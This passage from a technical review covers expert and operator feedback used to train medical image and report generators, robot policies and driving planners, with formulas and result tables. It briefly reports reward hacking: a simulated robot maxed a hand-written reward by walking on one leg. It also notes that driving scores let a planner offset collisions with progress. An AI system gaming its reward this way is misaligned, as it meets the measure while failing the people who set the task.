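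An expert pathologist then judged 3,936 of the model's images, about 250 per cell type, on seven criteria: cell size, the shape and size of the nucleus, the ratio of nucleus to cytoplasm, the colour and consistency of the cytoplasm, the pattern of DNA and protein in the nucleus, inclusions, and granules. A band neutrophil, for example, should have a horseshoe-shaped nucleus. An image that violated any criterion counted as implausible. To save time, the pathologist recorded only the verdicts, not the reasons. The pathologist judged 2,452 images (62%) implausible, including 86% of the images of basophils, one of the rarer white blood cells.

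Sun and colleagues used these verdicts to train a reward model R, which takes an image x and the cell type c it is meant to show. Write y = 1 for an image the pathologist accepted and y = 0 for one they rejected (the paper uses the opposite coding). The reward model minimises its squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \sum_{\text{synthetic}} \big(y - R_\phi(x,c)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{\text{real}} \big(y - R_\phi(x,c)\big)^2$$

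The second sum uses real images with cell types assigned at random. Here y is 1 if the random type is correct, which happens about one time in 16, and 0 otherwise. These examples take none of the pathologist's time, and they train the reward model to reject a realistic cell of the wrong type.

The last step trains the image generator again, using the reward as a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{synthetic}}\big[-R_\phi(x,c)\,\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big]$$

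This is a weighted form of imitation learning. The generator learns to reproduce its own images, and an image with a reward of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with a reward of 0.1. The second term keeps the generator close to the real images, much as a KL penalty keeps a policy close to its reference. DPO directly lowers the probability of a rejected output, but this loss has no negative weights, so it makes rejected images rarer only by making others more likely.

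### What the labels changed

A pathologist judged 400 images from the generator before this training and 400 from after it. The share judged plausible rose from 21% to 75%. All 16 cell types improved, but plausible basophil images rose from 4 out of 25 to all 25, while plausible monocyte images rose from 3 to only 10.

Sun and colleagues do not report whether this was the same pathologist, or whether the pathologist knew which model had produced each image. The standard also seems to have become stricter, since the acceptance rate for the original generator's images fell from 38% in the first round of labelling to 21% in the second, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Images from both generators were judged by the stricter standard in the second round, so the improvement is probably real. But a reward model trained on the first round would have learned a more lenient standard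 than the one used to test it.

The researchers also trained classifiers to identify cell types, using 128 images per type from each source, and tested them on the 512 real images they had kept back. This second test did not depend on anyone's opinion of the images. The F1 score combines how often a classifier is right when it names a type with the share of cells of that type it finds.

| Images used to train the classifier | F1 |
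|---|---|
| Synthetic, no feedback | 60.33 |
| Synthetic, automatic feedback | 63.47 |
| Synthetic, pathologist's labels only | 71.80 |
| Synthetic, pathologist's labels and relabelled real images | 75.80 |
| Real | 79.03 |

The full method closed about 83% of the gap between synthetic and real training images. Of the 15.5 points gained, 4 came from adding the relabelled real images. Automatic feedback from a classifier that checked only whether a cell matched the requested type helped much less. However, this feedback also influenced the generator through a different training method, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the human judgement.

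The pathologist also labelled band and segmented neutrophils separately. The original dataset had grouped them together, although a high proportion of band cells can be a sign of acute infection. With the new labels, the generator learned to produce each form on request, with 72% accuracy in a test of the new classes.

All the real images came from one medical centre and from slides chosen because they looked normal. The experiment therefore does not show whether the method works for cancerous cells, where extra examples might be most useful.

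### Studies since 2023

Few researchers have followed this example. As of October 2026, searches of the preprint server arXiv find only two later studies that train on experts' judgements, plus an earlier method that one of them builds on. The searches covered image generation, reconstruction and denoising, segmentation (outlining organs or lesions) and report writing, and found no report generator trained on radiologists' rankings of reports. Medical journals may contain relevant studies that these searches missed.

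*PrefPaint* (Bui, Phung and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which medical experts click "like" or "dislike" on synthetic images of polyps, which are growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The model paints a polyp into a marked area of a colonoscopy image to provide more examples for detection software. Training applies the DPO formula to each denoising step and treats every step towards a preferred image as better than the matching step towards a rejected one. Bui and colleagues do not report how many labels they used.

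To test the result, 28 people rated images from 1 to 5. Three were doctors, and most of the others were computer science students. For sessile polyps, which grow flat against the bowel wall, the average scores were:

| Model | Doctors | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.64 | 2.81 |
| Trained on expert feedback | 3.73 | 4.38 |

Doctors and non-experts both preferred the trained model, so non-experts could have chosen correctly between the two models. They would have been less useful for deciding whether the images were good enough, because they rated the original model near the middle of the scale, while the doctors rated it near the bottom. However, three doctors are too few to establish a medical standard, and all the participants were aged 30 or younger.

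Kang and Park (2025), in *Human-Guided Shade Artifact Suppression in CBCT-to-MDCT Translation via Schrödinger Bridge*, worked with cone-beam CT, a type of scan common in dentistry that often contains false shading. Their model converts these scans to look like cleaner hospital CT scans. Human experts marked 4,075 converted slices from an earlier model as good and 712 as bad. The network receives this label as an extra input during training, so there is no need for a reward model. At each denoising step it then combines a prediction s made with the label "good" and one made with no label:

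$$\tilde{s} = (1+w)\, s(x_t \mid \text{good}) - w\, s(x_t \mid \text{no label})$$

With w = 2, the combined prediction moves three times as far from the unlabelled one as the label alone would move it.

Two expert raters then compared versions of the same slice in a knockout tournament. Nine saved versions of the network, each run with six values of w, produced the 54 candidates, and the winner became a new training example. On the test set, the rate of complete shading removal was 96.23%, compared with 95.96% for the earlier method, which also used human feedback. The test set had 99 affected images from three patients, so the difference is less than one image.

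*Doctor Approved*, a 2025 paper by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, describes an approach that needs far fewer expert judgements. An experienced dermatologist wrote a checklist for each skin condition, covering location, type of lesion, shape and size, colour, and texture. For lupus, the checklist includes a butterfly-shaped rash across the cheeks. OpenAI's GPT-4o then checked the synthetic images against these checklists. Adding images from the trained generator improved a classifier's accuracy on 20 skin conditions by 9.02%.

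With this method, the dermatologist's workload no longer grows with the number of images, but the checklist has to cover possible errors in advance. Sun and colleagues had turned to a pathologist because they thought image generators could fail in too many unpredictable ways for anyone to write a rule against each.

### Archived reports as a substitute for rankings

Developers often use hospitals' large archives of radiologists' reports as preference data, treating the archived report as the preferred output and the model's own draft as the rejected one. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, point out that the two reports differ in phrasing and word order as well as in their findings. DPO may therefore teach the model to write like the radiologist without making it more accurate.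 Other methods also avoid asking clinicians to compare reports. Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues (2025), in *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation*, build pairs by random sampling, and *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) uses a language model to refine the reports.

Radiologists also refer to earlier scans, which the model may not have received. Suppose an archived report says that the fluid around a lung "has decreased since Tuesday", while the model's draft says only that there is a small amount of fluid. If the model received only today's X-ray, the draft is the better report, because the image doesn't show how much fluid there was on Tuesday. DPO would still train the model to make the archived wording more likely, and the model could learn to invent comparisons. A radiologist who judged both texts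 against today's image alone could choose the draft. Developers could also remove comparisons with earlier scans from the archived reports or give the model the earlier scan.

### Specialist time, rare diseases and privacy

None of the three studies that used experts' verdicts reports how long the labelling took, so the times here are rough estimates. If each image took 20 seconds, labelling 3,936 cells would take about 22 hours. Kang and Park's tournament needs 53 comparisons to pick a winner for each slice. Running it on all 712 bad slices would take 37,736 comparisons, or about 42 hours at four seconds each.

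Reports take longer because the radiologist has to read the scan before comparing the texts. At three minutes per pair, 4,000 pairs would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. Having a second radiologist check every pair would double that.

Smaller sets of labels may still be worthwhile. Sun and colleagues' classifier improved noticeably with a tenth of the pathologist's labels, or about 390 images. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that the quality of the training data mattered more than the quantity.

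The usefulness of experts' judgements also depends on what they are asked. *Deep generative model of the distal tibial classic metaphyseal lesion in infants* concerns a fracture near the ankle that can be a sign of child abuse. Three radiologists diagnosed it accurately on synthetic X-rays, but they were only 45% to 58% accurate at telling synthetic images from real ones, which is close to guessing. In *Latent Diffusion Models with Image-Derived Annotations for Enhanced AI-Assisted Cancer Diagnosis*, pathologists correctly identified a median of 55% of synthetic tissue images and 55% of real ones. When images are this realistic, asking experts whether they look real provides almost no training signal, but asking whether a particular fracture is visible can still separate useful images from misleading ones.

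For a rare disease, there are few real images to learn from and few specialists who have seen many cases. Privacy rules also make it harder for hospitals to combine their cases. Synthetic images avoid part of this problem. Wang and colleagues, for example, sent GPT-4o synthetic images instead of patient photographs. To judge a report, however, an expert needs to see the patient's actual scan. This may be one reason why the few clinician-labelled training sets contain images and not reports.

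### When clinicians disagree

Some disagreement reflects different priorities. *Radiology Report Generation via Multi-objective Preference Optimization* (2024) starts from the observation that some radiologists value fluent writing most and others clinical accuracy, although its rewards come from formulas, not radiologists' labels. Individual radiologists can also differ from a clear majority. In *Patch-Based Diffusion for Data-Efficient, Radiologist-Preferred MRI Reconstruction* (2025), at least two of three radiologists preferred the new method in 55 of 60 cases, but one of the three preferred it in only 50 and so disagreed with the majority in at least five.

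Other disagreements concern what the image shows. *SPA* (2024) studied outlines of the optic cup, a hollow in the optic nerve that doctors measure when checking for glaucoma. It found that each clinician drew the outline consistently, but that clinicians differed considerably from one another. This suggests that the differences are lasting habits rather than random errors, so collecting more outlines from the same clinicians would not remove them. SPA therefore adapts to each clinician who uses it.

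A single reference outline does not show how clinicians' outlines vary. *Model Agnostic Preference Optimization for Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) builds preference pairs by comparing a model's outlines with a reference, without asking a clinician to choose. If the reference follows one clinician's habits, training will favour those habits even where another clinician would reasonably outline the image differently.

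Preference training can also exaggerate a small majority. Suppose 60% of radiologists prefer a report that calls a shadow benign and 40% prefer one that calls it suspicious. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the reports' scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if every radiologist were unsure and chose "benign" 60% of the time, so the reward does not distinguish disagreement from shared doubt. If the original model gives the two reports equal probability, the best policy under the KL-penalized objective favours the benign report by a ratio of

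$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 58 to 1, so the trained model would choose "benign" over "suspicious" 98% of the time, although four in ten radiologists disagreed. With β = 1, the model would reproduce the 60–40 split, but each patient's report would then depend partly on chance.

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) notes that this kind of training assumes one model can represent many people's preferences by combining them, and that economists disagree about whether preferences can be combined at all. In medicine, whether clinicians' judgements can be combined probably depends on what they are asked to judge. A majority vote is reasonable for faults that nearly every specialist would recognise, such as an impossible nucleus, because it mostly removes careless mistakes.

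A vote among clinicians is a weaker training target when a boundary is uncertain, since voting on each pixel can produce an outline that no clinician drew. When the diagnosis of a shadow is uncertain, the best report may describe the shadow, state the doubt and recommend another test, but raters can choose that report only if it is among the options. If a biopsy later settles the diagnosis, its result is a better label than the vote. Adapting the model to each clinician avoids a forced compromise, but it also preserves that clinician's errors, such as always drawing the optic cup too large.

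## Operators' comparisons and corrections of robots

Robot mistakes are usually easier to recognise than errors in a radiology report, which take years of training to spot and which radiologists may disagree about. When a robot arm drops a cup or jams a peg against the edge of its hole, the person supervising it sees the failure at once and can often take the controls and finish the job.

When an operator corrects a robot, the recording contains both the action that led to trouble and a way out of it, as with driver takeovers. Demonstrations usually show neither. This matters because robot data is expensive. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Pure Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models* that collecting it takes a lot of money and labour and that rare cases are still underrepresented.

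### Comparing short clips

Researchers first had people judge robots' behaviour rather than correct it. Christiano and colleagues (2017) needed about 700 comparisons of short clips for each simulated robot task. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) designed *PEBBLE* to learn more from each comparison. Before anyone compares clips, the policy explores with a reward for reaching positions unlike those it has already visited, so that people can compare recognisable movements instead of random twitching. The method also keeps all the policy's past experience and rescores it whenever the reward model changes, whereas the 2017 method learned only from fresh experience. People are then shown the pairs of clips for which the reward model's prediction is most uncertain.

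In most of the PEBBLE experiments, a program took the person's place and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these answers, PEBBLE learned three simulated walking and running tasks as well as the same algorithm trained directly on the true reward. A modernised version of the 2017 method, even with up to 2,100 answers, did worse than its own algorithm trained on the true reward.

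Lee and colleagues then compared one-second clips themselves, spending at most an hour per task. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900. With 200, they taught a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. They used another 200 to fix a case of reward hacking, in which a two-legged robot had earned the maximum score from a hand-written reward by walking on one leg. People who, unlike the researchers, did not know how the method worked might have needed more comparisons.

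All of this happened in simulation, where a robot can easily practice between questions. A physical robot has to carry out every movement the operator compares. A comparison also doesn't show what the policy should do instead. If both attempts to hang a cup on a hook miss, the operator can say which came closer, but taking the controls and hanging the cup is more useful.

### Turning a takeover into labels

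Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, base a training method on such takeovers. They start with OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model that outputs actions as tokens, and train it to imitate expert demonstrations of a task. An operator then watches the robot attempt the task and takes over with a SpaceMouse, a kind of three-dimensional joystick, when it runs into difficulty.

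The method marks the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable and everything else as desirable, including the operator's corrections and the policy's earlier actions in the attempt. Failed actions and corrections are scarce compared with demonstrations, so the method fills half of each training batch with demonstrations, a quarter with corrections and a quarter with failed actions.

These labels do not form the preference pairs that DPO needs, which compare two responses to the same situation, such as two chatbot replies to one question. After a robot arm knocks over a stack of blocks, the operator's correction starts from the toppled blocks, and rebuilding the stack by hand would leave the blocks in slightly different places. TakeAD, the driving method, avoided this problem only because a program proposed its own action at every moment alongside the planner. GRAPE, a 2024 method that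 ranks whole attempts at a robot task, needs successes and failures from matching starting conditions, which Xia and colleagues consider infeasible outside a simulator.

They therefore use KTO, which needs only one label per action. Its loss is computed from token probabilities, which are a poor measure of how wrong a movement is. Suppose the model divides sideways movement into 100 numbered steps and the operator's action falls in step 50. A policy that chooses step 51 is almost right, while one that chooses step 95 sends the arm the wrong way, but the loss is the same for both if they give step 50 the same probability.

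To allow for this, the method converts the policy's chosen tokens back into a movement and measures its distance $l_i$ from the recorded one. It then divides by the total distance in the batch and uses the result to set KTO's weights separately for each example, $\lambda_D$ for a desirable action and $\lambda_U$ for an undesirable one:

$$w_i = \frac{l_i}{\sum_j l_j}, \qquad \lambda_D = 1 - e^{-\beta_D w_i}, \qquad \lambda_U = e^{-\beta_U w_i}$$

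If both β values are 5, a correction that accounts for 40% of the batch's total distance gets a weight of 0.86, and one that accounts for 5% gets 0.22, so training concentrates on corrections that the policy is far from reproducing. The order reverses for failed actions. One that the policy has already moved well away from (40%) gets 0.14, and one that it would still nearly repeat (5%) gets 0.78. The weights change how much each example counts, but within an example the loss still doesn't distinguish a near miss from a large error.

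The ten-action rule is crude because an action can be partly correct. Just before a takeover, the gripper may be holding the object correctly while the arm moves to the wrong place. Penalizing those actions in full would teach the policy to let go, so the team leaves the gripper out of the penalty.

### What the corrections added

The main test used four simulated tasks, such as stacking three blocks and preparing a coffee machine. The base policy learned from 300 demonstrations, and each method then learned from 50 supervised attempts per task.

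| Method | How it uses the supervised attempts | Mean success |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | Not at all | 40.5% |
| DAgger | Imitates them along with the demonstrations | 39.0% |
| Sirius | Imitates them, with more weight on corrections | 39.5% |
| DPO | Pairs each action with an artificially disturbed one | 37.0% |
| TPO (from GRAPE) | Compares good and bad trajectories | 41.5% |
| KTO | Labels without the new weights | 44.5% |
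| Action Preference Optimization | Labels with the new weights | 48.0% |

(The paper prints 43.5% for KTO, but its four task results average 44.5%.)

Imitating the corrections did not help, although it had in the driving experiments. Xia and colleagues say this is because the recoveries were messy while the demonstrations were tidy, and because plain imitation does nothing to keep the policy close to its earlier behavior. DPO did worst, and its rejected actions were the only ones that no robot had actually performed.

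The new weights beat ordinary KTO on two of the four tasks and tied on the other two. With about 50 trials per task, the 7.5-point gain over the base policy is roughly one and a half standard errors, and the 3.5-point gain over KTO could easily be due to chance.

Tests on a physical robot gave stronger evidence. After 100 demonstrations and 20 supervised attempts, the robot had to pick up a square block with a hole and fit it over a peg. Success rose from 65% to 85%, which is only four more successes in 20 trials. But the team also ran tests with the peg moved, a different tablecloth and a different peg colour. Across all four conditions, the trained policy succeeded in 45 of 80 trials and the base policy in 25. On two further tasks, success rose from 70% to 90% and from 85% to 100%.

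Learning from corrections in a changed setting can also damage performance in the original one. In simulation, the success rate on the original tasks fell from 39.3% to 30.7% when policies imitated a few supervised attempts with new positions, backgrounds and textures. Policies trained with Action Preference Optimization reached 45.3%. All these results measure only whether the robot finished the task, so an attempt that ends with a dropped block counts the same as one that ends with the arm hovering above it.

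### Adding an estimate of progress

When an operator steps in only to correct a robot's mistakes, the corrections give little information about the periods when nothing goes wrong. RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, combines corrections with a learned estimate of how well each attempt is going (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π*0.6*).

The robot attempts a task many times, sometimes alone and sometimes with an operator ready to take over, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Every time step costs 1 point and a failed attempt costs a large additional penalty. A separate network, the value function V, learns from these records to look at the camera images and predict the points still to come. For an attempt on course to succeed, this is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of what the robot did over the next N steps is then

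$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function estimates that a shirt needs another 300 steps, and 50 steps later it estimates 220. The robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50, so the advantage is −50 − 220 + 300 = +30. If the sleeve had snagged and the new estimate were 340, the advantage would be −90.

RECAP adds the advantage to the policy's input as text instead of using it to raise or lower the probability of an action. Each training example is labeled "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether the advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, and the policy learns to reproduce both kinds. In deployment, the policy always receives the positive label. This method suits a policy that produces movements by flow matching, a relative of diffusion, because training never needs the exact probability of a movement. It also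 lets the policy learn from bad attempts without imitating them in deployment.

Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function estimates. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes operators always make good corrections. They also say that taking over disrupts the task, that even experts vary in quality, and that corrections cannot improve finer points such as speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to demonstrate solutions the policy would not find alone.

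On two of the hardest tasks, making a double espresso and folding varied laundry (tested on button-up shirts), the model had more than twice as many successes per hour as it did after training on demonstrations of the task, and about half the failure rate. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The company also reports running the espresso robot for 13 hours straight. The company ran these evaluations itself, and its own raters judged success.

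Most of the gain in output probably came from speed. If failures fell from 20% to 10%, successes per attempt would rise by only an eighth, far short of a doubling. Corrections do little for speed, so much of the gain is likely due to the value function. Two other experiments used no corrections. In one, two rounds of practice raised the hourly output of folded T-shirts and shorts by 50%. In the other, the robot often left a T-shirt's collar facing down at first, but after two rounds of 600 attempts judged under a strict rule, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

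To train robots to assemble cardboard boxes, the team used 600 unaided attempts and 360 supervised ones in each round. Output fell after the first round but reached double its starting level after the second. The experiment does not separate the effect of the operators' input from that of the extra practice.

The value function helped partly because of how RECAP used it. On the T-shirt task, the team also trained policies on the same recordings with PPO and with a method that weights each imitated action by its advantage. Neither came close to RECAP's output, though the second method's policy usually succeeded, but slowly.

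The reward in RECAP measures completion and time. Spilling coffee counts as a failure, as does running out of time, which caused most of the failures in box assembly, and the penalty is the same for both. The formula does not penalize a fast, rough movement that succeeds. SafeVLA and ShieldVLA instead treat safety as a constraint. RECAP's raters also judge a folded shirt by the company's standard, which may not match how the shirt's owner wants it handled.

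### Asking for the reason

As with driver takeovers, the labels in both robot studies leave out the reason for the correction. An arm about to hit someone's hand and an arm fumbling with a sock get the same label. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to collect the reason along with the preference. The experiments used a simulated racing car seen from above, not a physical robot.

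For each pair of clips, the method asks a person whether the first is safe and whether the second is safe. If only one is safe, it wins automatically. If both are, the person picks the better one or calls a tie. The answer becomes a number μ, the target probability that the first clip is better. A win for safety gives μ = 1, and an ordinary win gives μ = 0.75. (If the second clip wins, the values are 0 and 0.25.) With p as the Bradley-Terry probability, the reward model minimises

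$$-\mu \log p - (1-\mu)\log(1-p)$$

This loss is lowest when p equals μ. For an ordinary win, p reaches 0.75 when the two scores differ by log 3, or about 1.1, and any larger gap raises the loss. For a safety win, no finite gap minimizes the loss, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

Kazantzidis and colleagues state as a theorem that reward models trained this way put safety first, but their proof shows only that safety labels have a stronger influence on predictions the model is unsure about. A planner that adds up rewards over many steps could still drive briefly onto the grass if doing so gained enough speed. The scheme also discards some of the person's feedback, because μ is 0.5 both when two clips are unsafe and when they are equally good.

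After 500 pairs, the car that learned from preferences with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than cars that learned from preferences alone. It slowed down for bends, and it covered less track than the car trained on preferences with ties allowed. Plain preferences had no obvious safety advantage over labelling individual moments as good, neutral or unsafe. Collecting reasons added only about four minutes over the whole set, as each pair took 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 7.4 for preferences with ties.

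People also agreed more readily about danger than about quality. A second person labelled the same 600 pairs. Among the pairs both people answered, they disagreed on 6 of the 293 with at least one unsafe clip and 22 of the 97 with two safe clips. Both had skipped 172 pairs, many of them ambiguous, so real agreement is probably lower. Keeping the safety answers separate from the ordinary ones also limits the harm from careless labelling. When the researchers corrupted 60% of the ordinary answers, the car drove somewhat worse but still stayed off the grass almost entirely. Errors in the safety answers were much more damaging, and the method broke down when more than about 15% of them were wrong.

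Several hazards at once are harder to handle. With potholes on the track, lowering the pothole weight from 1 to 0.95 produced a car that almost never left the road but hit more potholes, and lowering the grass weight did the opposite. When other cars were added, lowering the weight of ordinary preferences to 0.75 reduced collisions with cars but increased contact with grass and potholes. When collisions were given less weight, the car hit more potholes as well, because the impacts pushed it into them.

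### Robot time, attention and dangerous failures

The box experiment gives an idea of the time and labour involved. Each round had 960 attempts, each limited to ten minutes. If attempts averaged five minutes, a round would take 80 robot-hours, with an operator watching for 30 of them. After every attempt, someone also has to judge the result and flatten a new box, refill the coffee or crumple the shirt again. Amin and colleagues say their system still depends on people for labelling, interventions and resets.

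Supervision yields fewer corrections per attempt as the policy improves. If a robot fails half the time, an operator who wants 50 corrections must watch about 100 attempts. At a failure rate of 5%, the same 50 corrections take 1,000 attempts, and the operator spends nearly all of that time watching a robot that needs no help. Long stretches of this tire operators and make them react late.

Labels can be wrong when operators react late. Xia and colleagues recorded their real-robot demonstrations at 20 actions per second, so the ten actions before a takeover cover half a second. If the operator needs a full second to notice a mistake and take over, the ten marked actions come after the mistake, and the method labels the mistake itself as desirable. A longer window would include the mistake but would also mark more good actions as undesirable. RECAP's value function can help by registering a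 drop in expected progress before the operator reacts, provided that it has learned to recognise the early signs.

Some failures are too dangerous to allow, so they don't appear in recordings. For example, an operator should stop an arm before it reaches a person's face. Kazantzidis and colleagues collect examples of such failures inside a learned simulator, a network trained on past recordings to predict the next camera image from the previous images and the chosen action. A person drove in the simulator for ten episodes of about 30 seconds, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. The pairs of clips came from these drives, so training the reward model involved no off-road driving outside the simulator. By comparison, an ordinary reinforcement learning method that practised in the original environment took roughly 50,000 steps there.

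The learned simulator, however, can only predict events like those in its recordings, so the 600 episodes used to train it had to include some unsafe driving. For physical robots, the researchers suggest staging mild failures, such as letting a vehicle roll into foam or having an arm drop plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. Reward models trained this way can rely on superficial cues. The racing car coped when either the road or the grass changed colour, but drove much worse when both did, probably because the reward model had learned to treat grey as safe and green as dangerous. Collisions with foam would provide examples of contact, but not of how a person moves when an arm swings towards them.

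## Computed safety scores as the reward for driving

Developers can test a driving plan for collisions without a physical car or a human judge. A program takes a map and the recorded positions of other road users, simulates the plan, and checks whether the car hits anything or leaves the road. Whether the simulated car does either is a matter of fact, and the check gives the same result every time, whereas two human raters may score the same path differently.

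Scoring also takes little enough computation to cover every scene. Waymo published ratings for 1,437 paths, while Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, computed scores for 8,192 paths in each of roughly 103,000 training scenes, or more than 800 million in total. But the program needs accurate maps and labelled positions, so it can't score raw video from a fleet of cars. Yang and colleagues add that fixed rules often fail to capture how road users interact, such as whether a car yields at the right moment.

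### How PDMS scores a plan

The usual reward of this kind is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS). *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, explains how to compute it. The planner receives the sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive and plans the next four seconds. A controller then steers a simplified model of the car along the plan, adjusting its course ten times a second, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is based on the simulated car's motion, which can be smoother than the plan.

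The score combines five terms, each between 0 and 1:

| Term | How the program sets it |
|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 0 for hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 for hitting a static object, otherwise 1 |
| Drivable-area compliance (DAC) | 0 if the car leaves the road, otherwise 1 |
| Ego progress (EP) | Distance along the route, divided by an estimate of how far a car could safely get |
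| Time to collision (TTC) | 0 if the car would soon hit something by keeping its speed and heading, otherwise 1 |
| Comfort (C) | 0 if acceleration, turning or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) exceeds a fixed limit, otherwise 1 |

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

A plan with a progress score of 0.8 and the maximum on every other term scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.917. A plan that leaves the road scores 0, whatever its other scores. Many papers multiply the result by 100, so 0.917 becomes 91.7.

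The weighted part allows some odd trade-offs. A car that makes full progress but follows the vehicle in front too closely scores 7/12, or 0.583, the same as a car that never moves when it could have driven on.

Multiplying by NC and DAC stops a plan from making up for a collision with progress in the same scene, but a planner can still make up for it with progress in other scenes. Over 12 similar scenes, a cautious planner that always has a progress of 0.8 averages 0.917, the same as a planner that scores 1 in eleven scenes and hits a pedestrian in the twelfth. Researchers who treat safety as a hard constraint want to rule out trading collisions for progress in this way.

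The weights of 5, 5 and 2 come from an earlier rule-based planner and a 2023 driving competition. *NAVSIM* reports that equal weights would have left the top three entries in its 2024 challenge in the same order. This suggests that rankings of finished planners don't depend heavily on the exact weights, but it doesn't show how a planner would behave after training on different ones.

The benchmark also leaves out easy scenes. On the original recordings, a car that kept its speed and heading constant scored 79, and the human driver scored 91. The NAVSIM team removed scenes in which this constant policy scored above 80. They also removed scenes in which the human scored below 80, many of which had labelling errors. On the remaining scenes, the constant policy scores 22 and the human scores 95.

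### What EPDMS adds

NAVSIM's original software also checks whether the car drives in the right direction, but PDMS gives this check a weight of zero. The benchmark's second version introduced the Extended PDMS (EPDMS), which multiplies the score by the result of this check. EPDMS also checks whether the car obeys traffic lights and keeps its lane, and it covers more aspects of comfort.

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these checks. The direction check adds up how far the car travels against the traffic within any one second. Less than 2 m gets full marks, 2 to 6 m gets half, and more than 6 m gets 0. EPDMS doesn't count distance inside junctions. The lane-keeping check fails if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre line of its route for about two seconds outside junctions.

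One new comfort check includes the car's recorded motion before the plan begins, so a plan that starts with a sudden change can fail. Another compares two successive plans and fails them if they would have the car accelerate or turn too differently at the same moment. The full test also has a second stage, in which the planner plans again from synthetic images of the scene with the car in a different position.

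EPDMS results are comparable only if they come from the same version of the scoring software. *Vault* (Xing, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reports that its planner scored 88.3 with the original version and that the same planner scored 91.2 with a corrected one.

### Turning scores into preference pairs

DriveDPO uses PDMS to build preference pairs. Its planner assigns a probability to each of 8,192 ready-made paths, which Shang and colleagues obtained by grouping similar human drives.

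Training begins with a target that combines the score with similarity to the human driver. If d(a) is the distance between path a and the path the human drove, the method's formula simplifies to

$$p_{\text{target}}(a) \ \propto\ \text{PDMS}(a)\; e^{-0.1\,d(a)}$$

A path that leaves the road gets a target probability of 0, however closely it follows the human's path. Among paths with equal scores, those closer to the human's get higher targets. The planner learns to match these probabilities over 30 passes through the data.

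Preference training then takes another 10 passes. For each scene:

1. The planner draws 1,024 paths from its current probabilities.
2. The path with the highest target becomes the preferred one, $y_w$. It is safe, makes good progress and resembles the human's.
3. From the paths with a PDMS below 0.3, the program takes the one closest to the human's as the rejected path, $y_l$.
4. The planner trains on this pair with the DPO loss, plus two terms that limit how far it drifts from its earlier behaviour.

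Suppose the car in front brakes hard and the human driver stops a metre behind it. One candidate path stops two metres behind the car, another stops a metre and a half too late and hits it, and a third swerves off the road. Rejecting the late stop would teach the planner more than rejecting the swerve, because the late stop is close to the human's path and is therefore a mistake the planner is much more likely to make. A planner trained on human driving rarely swerves off the road anyway, so it would learn little from a pair that rejects the swerve. Rejecting the path with the lowest target score would be the simplest way to build a pair, but that path could be the swerve.

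Shang and colleagues compared this choice with two others:

| Rejected path | NC | DAC | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no preference training) | 97.9 | 97.3 | 88.8 |
| Lowest target | 98.4 | 97.5 | 89.3 |
| Unsafe path closest to the preferred path | 98.1 | 98.2 | 89.7 |
| Unsafe path closest to the human's | 98.5 | 98.1 | 90.0 |

Training on the simplest pairs raised the score by 0.5, and choosing the rejected path more carefully added another 0.7. Much of the 0.7 gain came from fewer departures from the road, which fell from 2.5% of scenes to 1.9%. (The paper's text gives larger gains over the simplest pairs, but those figures match the gains over no preference training.)

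Another comparison by Shang and colleagues shows why the training target should include the human's path. Before any preference training, a planner that learned only from the human's path scored 82.5, one that learned only from PDMS scored 87.2, and one that learned from both scored 88.8. The planner trained only on PDMS made the most progress, but it collided more than the one trained only on the human's path, even though a serious collision sets PDMS to 0. Its collision term was 95.3, compared with a better 97.6 for the planner that learned only from the human's path. Shang and colleagues attribute this to aggressive driving.

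DriveDPO also did slightly better than the other planners compared on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test. It had a driving score of 62.0 and completed 30.6% of routes successfully, compared with 59.9 and 30.0% for TCP, the next best. But its comfort score was 26.8, well below the 46.0 of VAD, an older planner trained by imitation.

Each scene yields only one pair, although the program has scored many more paths. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses KTO to learn from more of these paths. It keeps the quarter of candidates closest to the human's path, labels those above one reward threshold good and those below a lower threshold bad, and uses the rest to estimate KTO's reference point.

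### Reinforcement learning on the score itself

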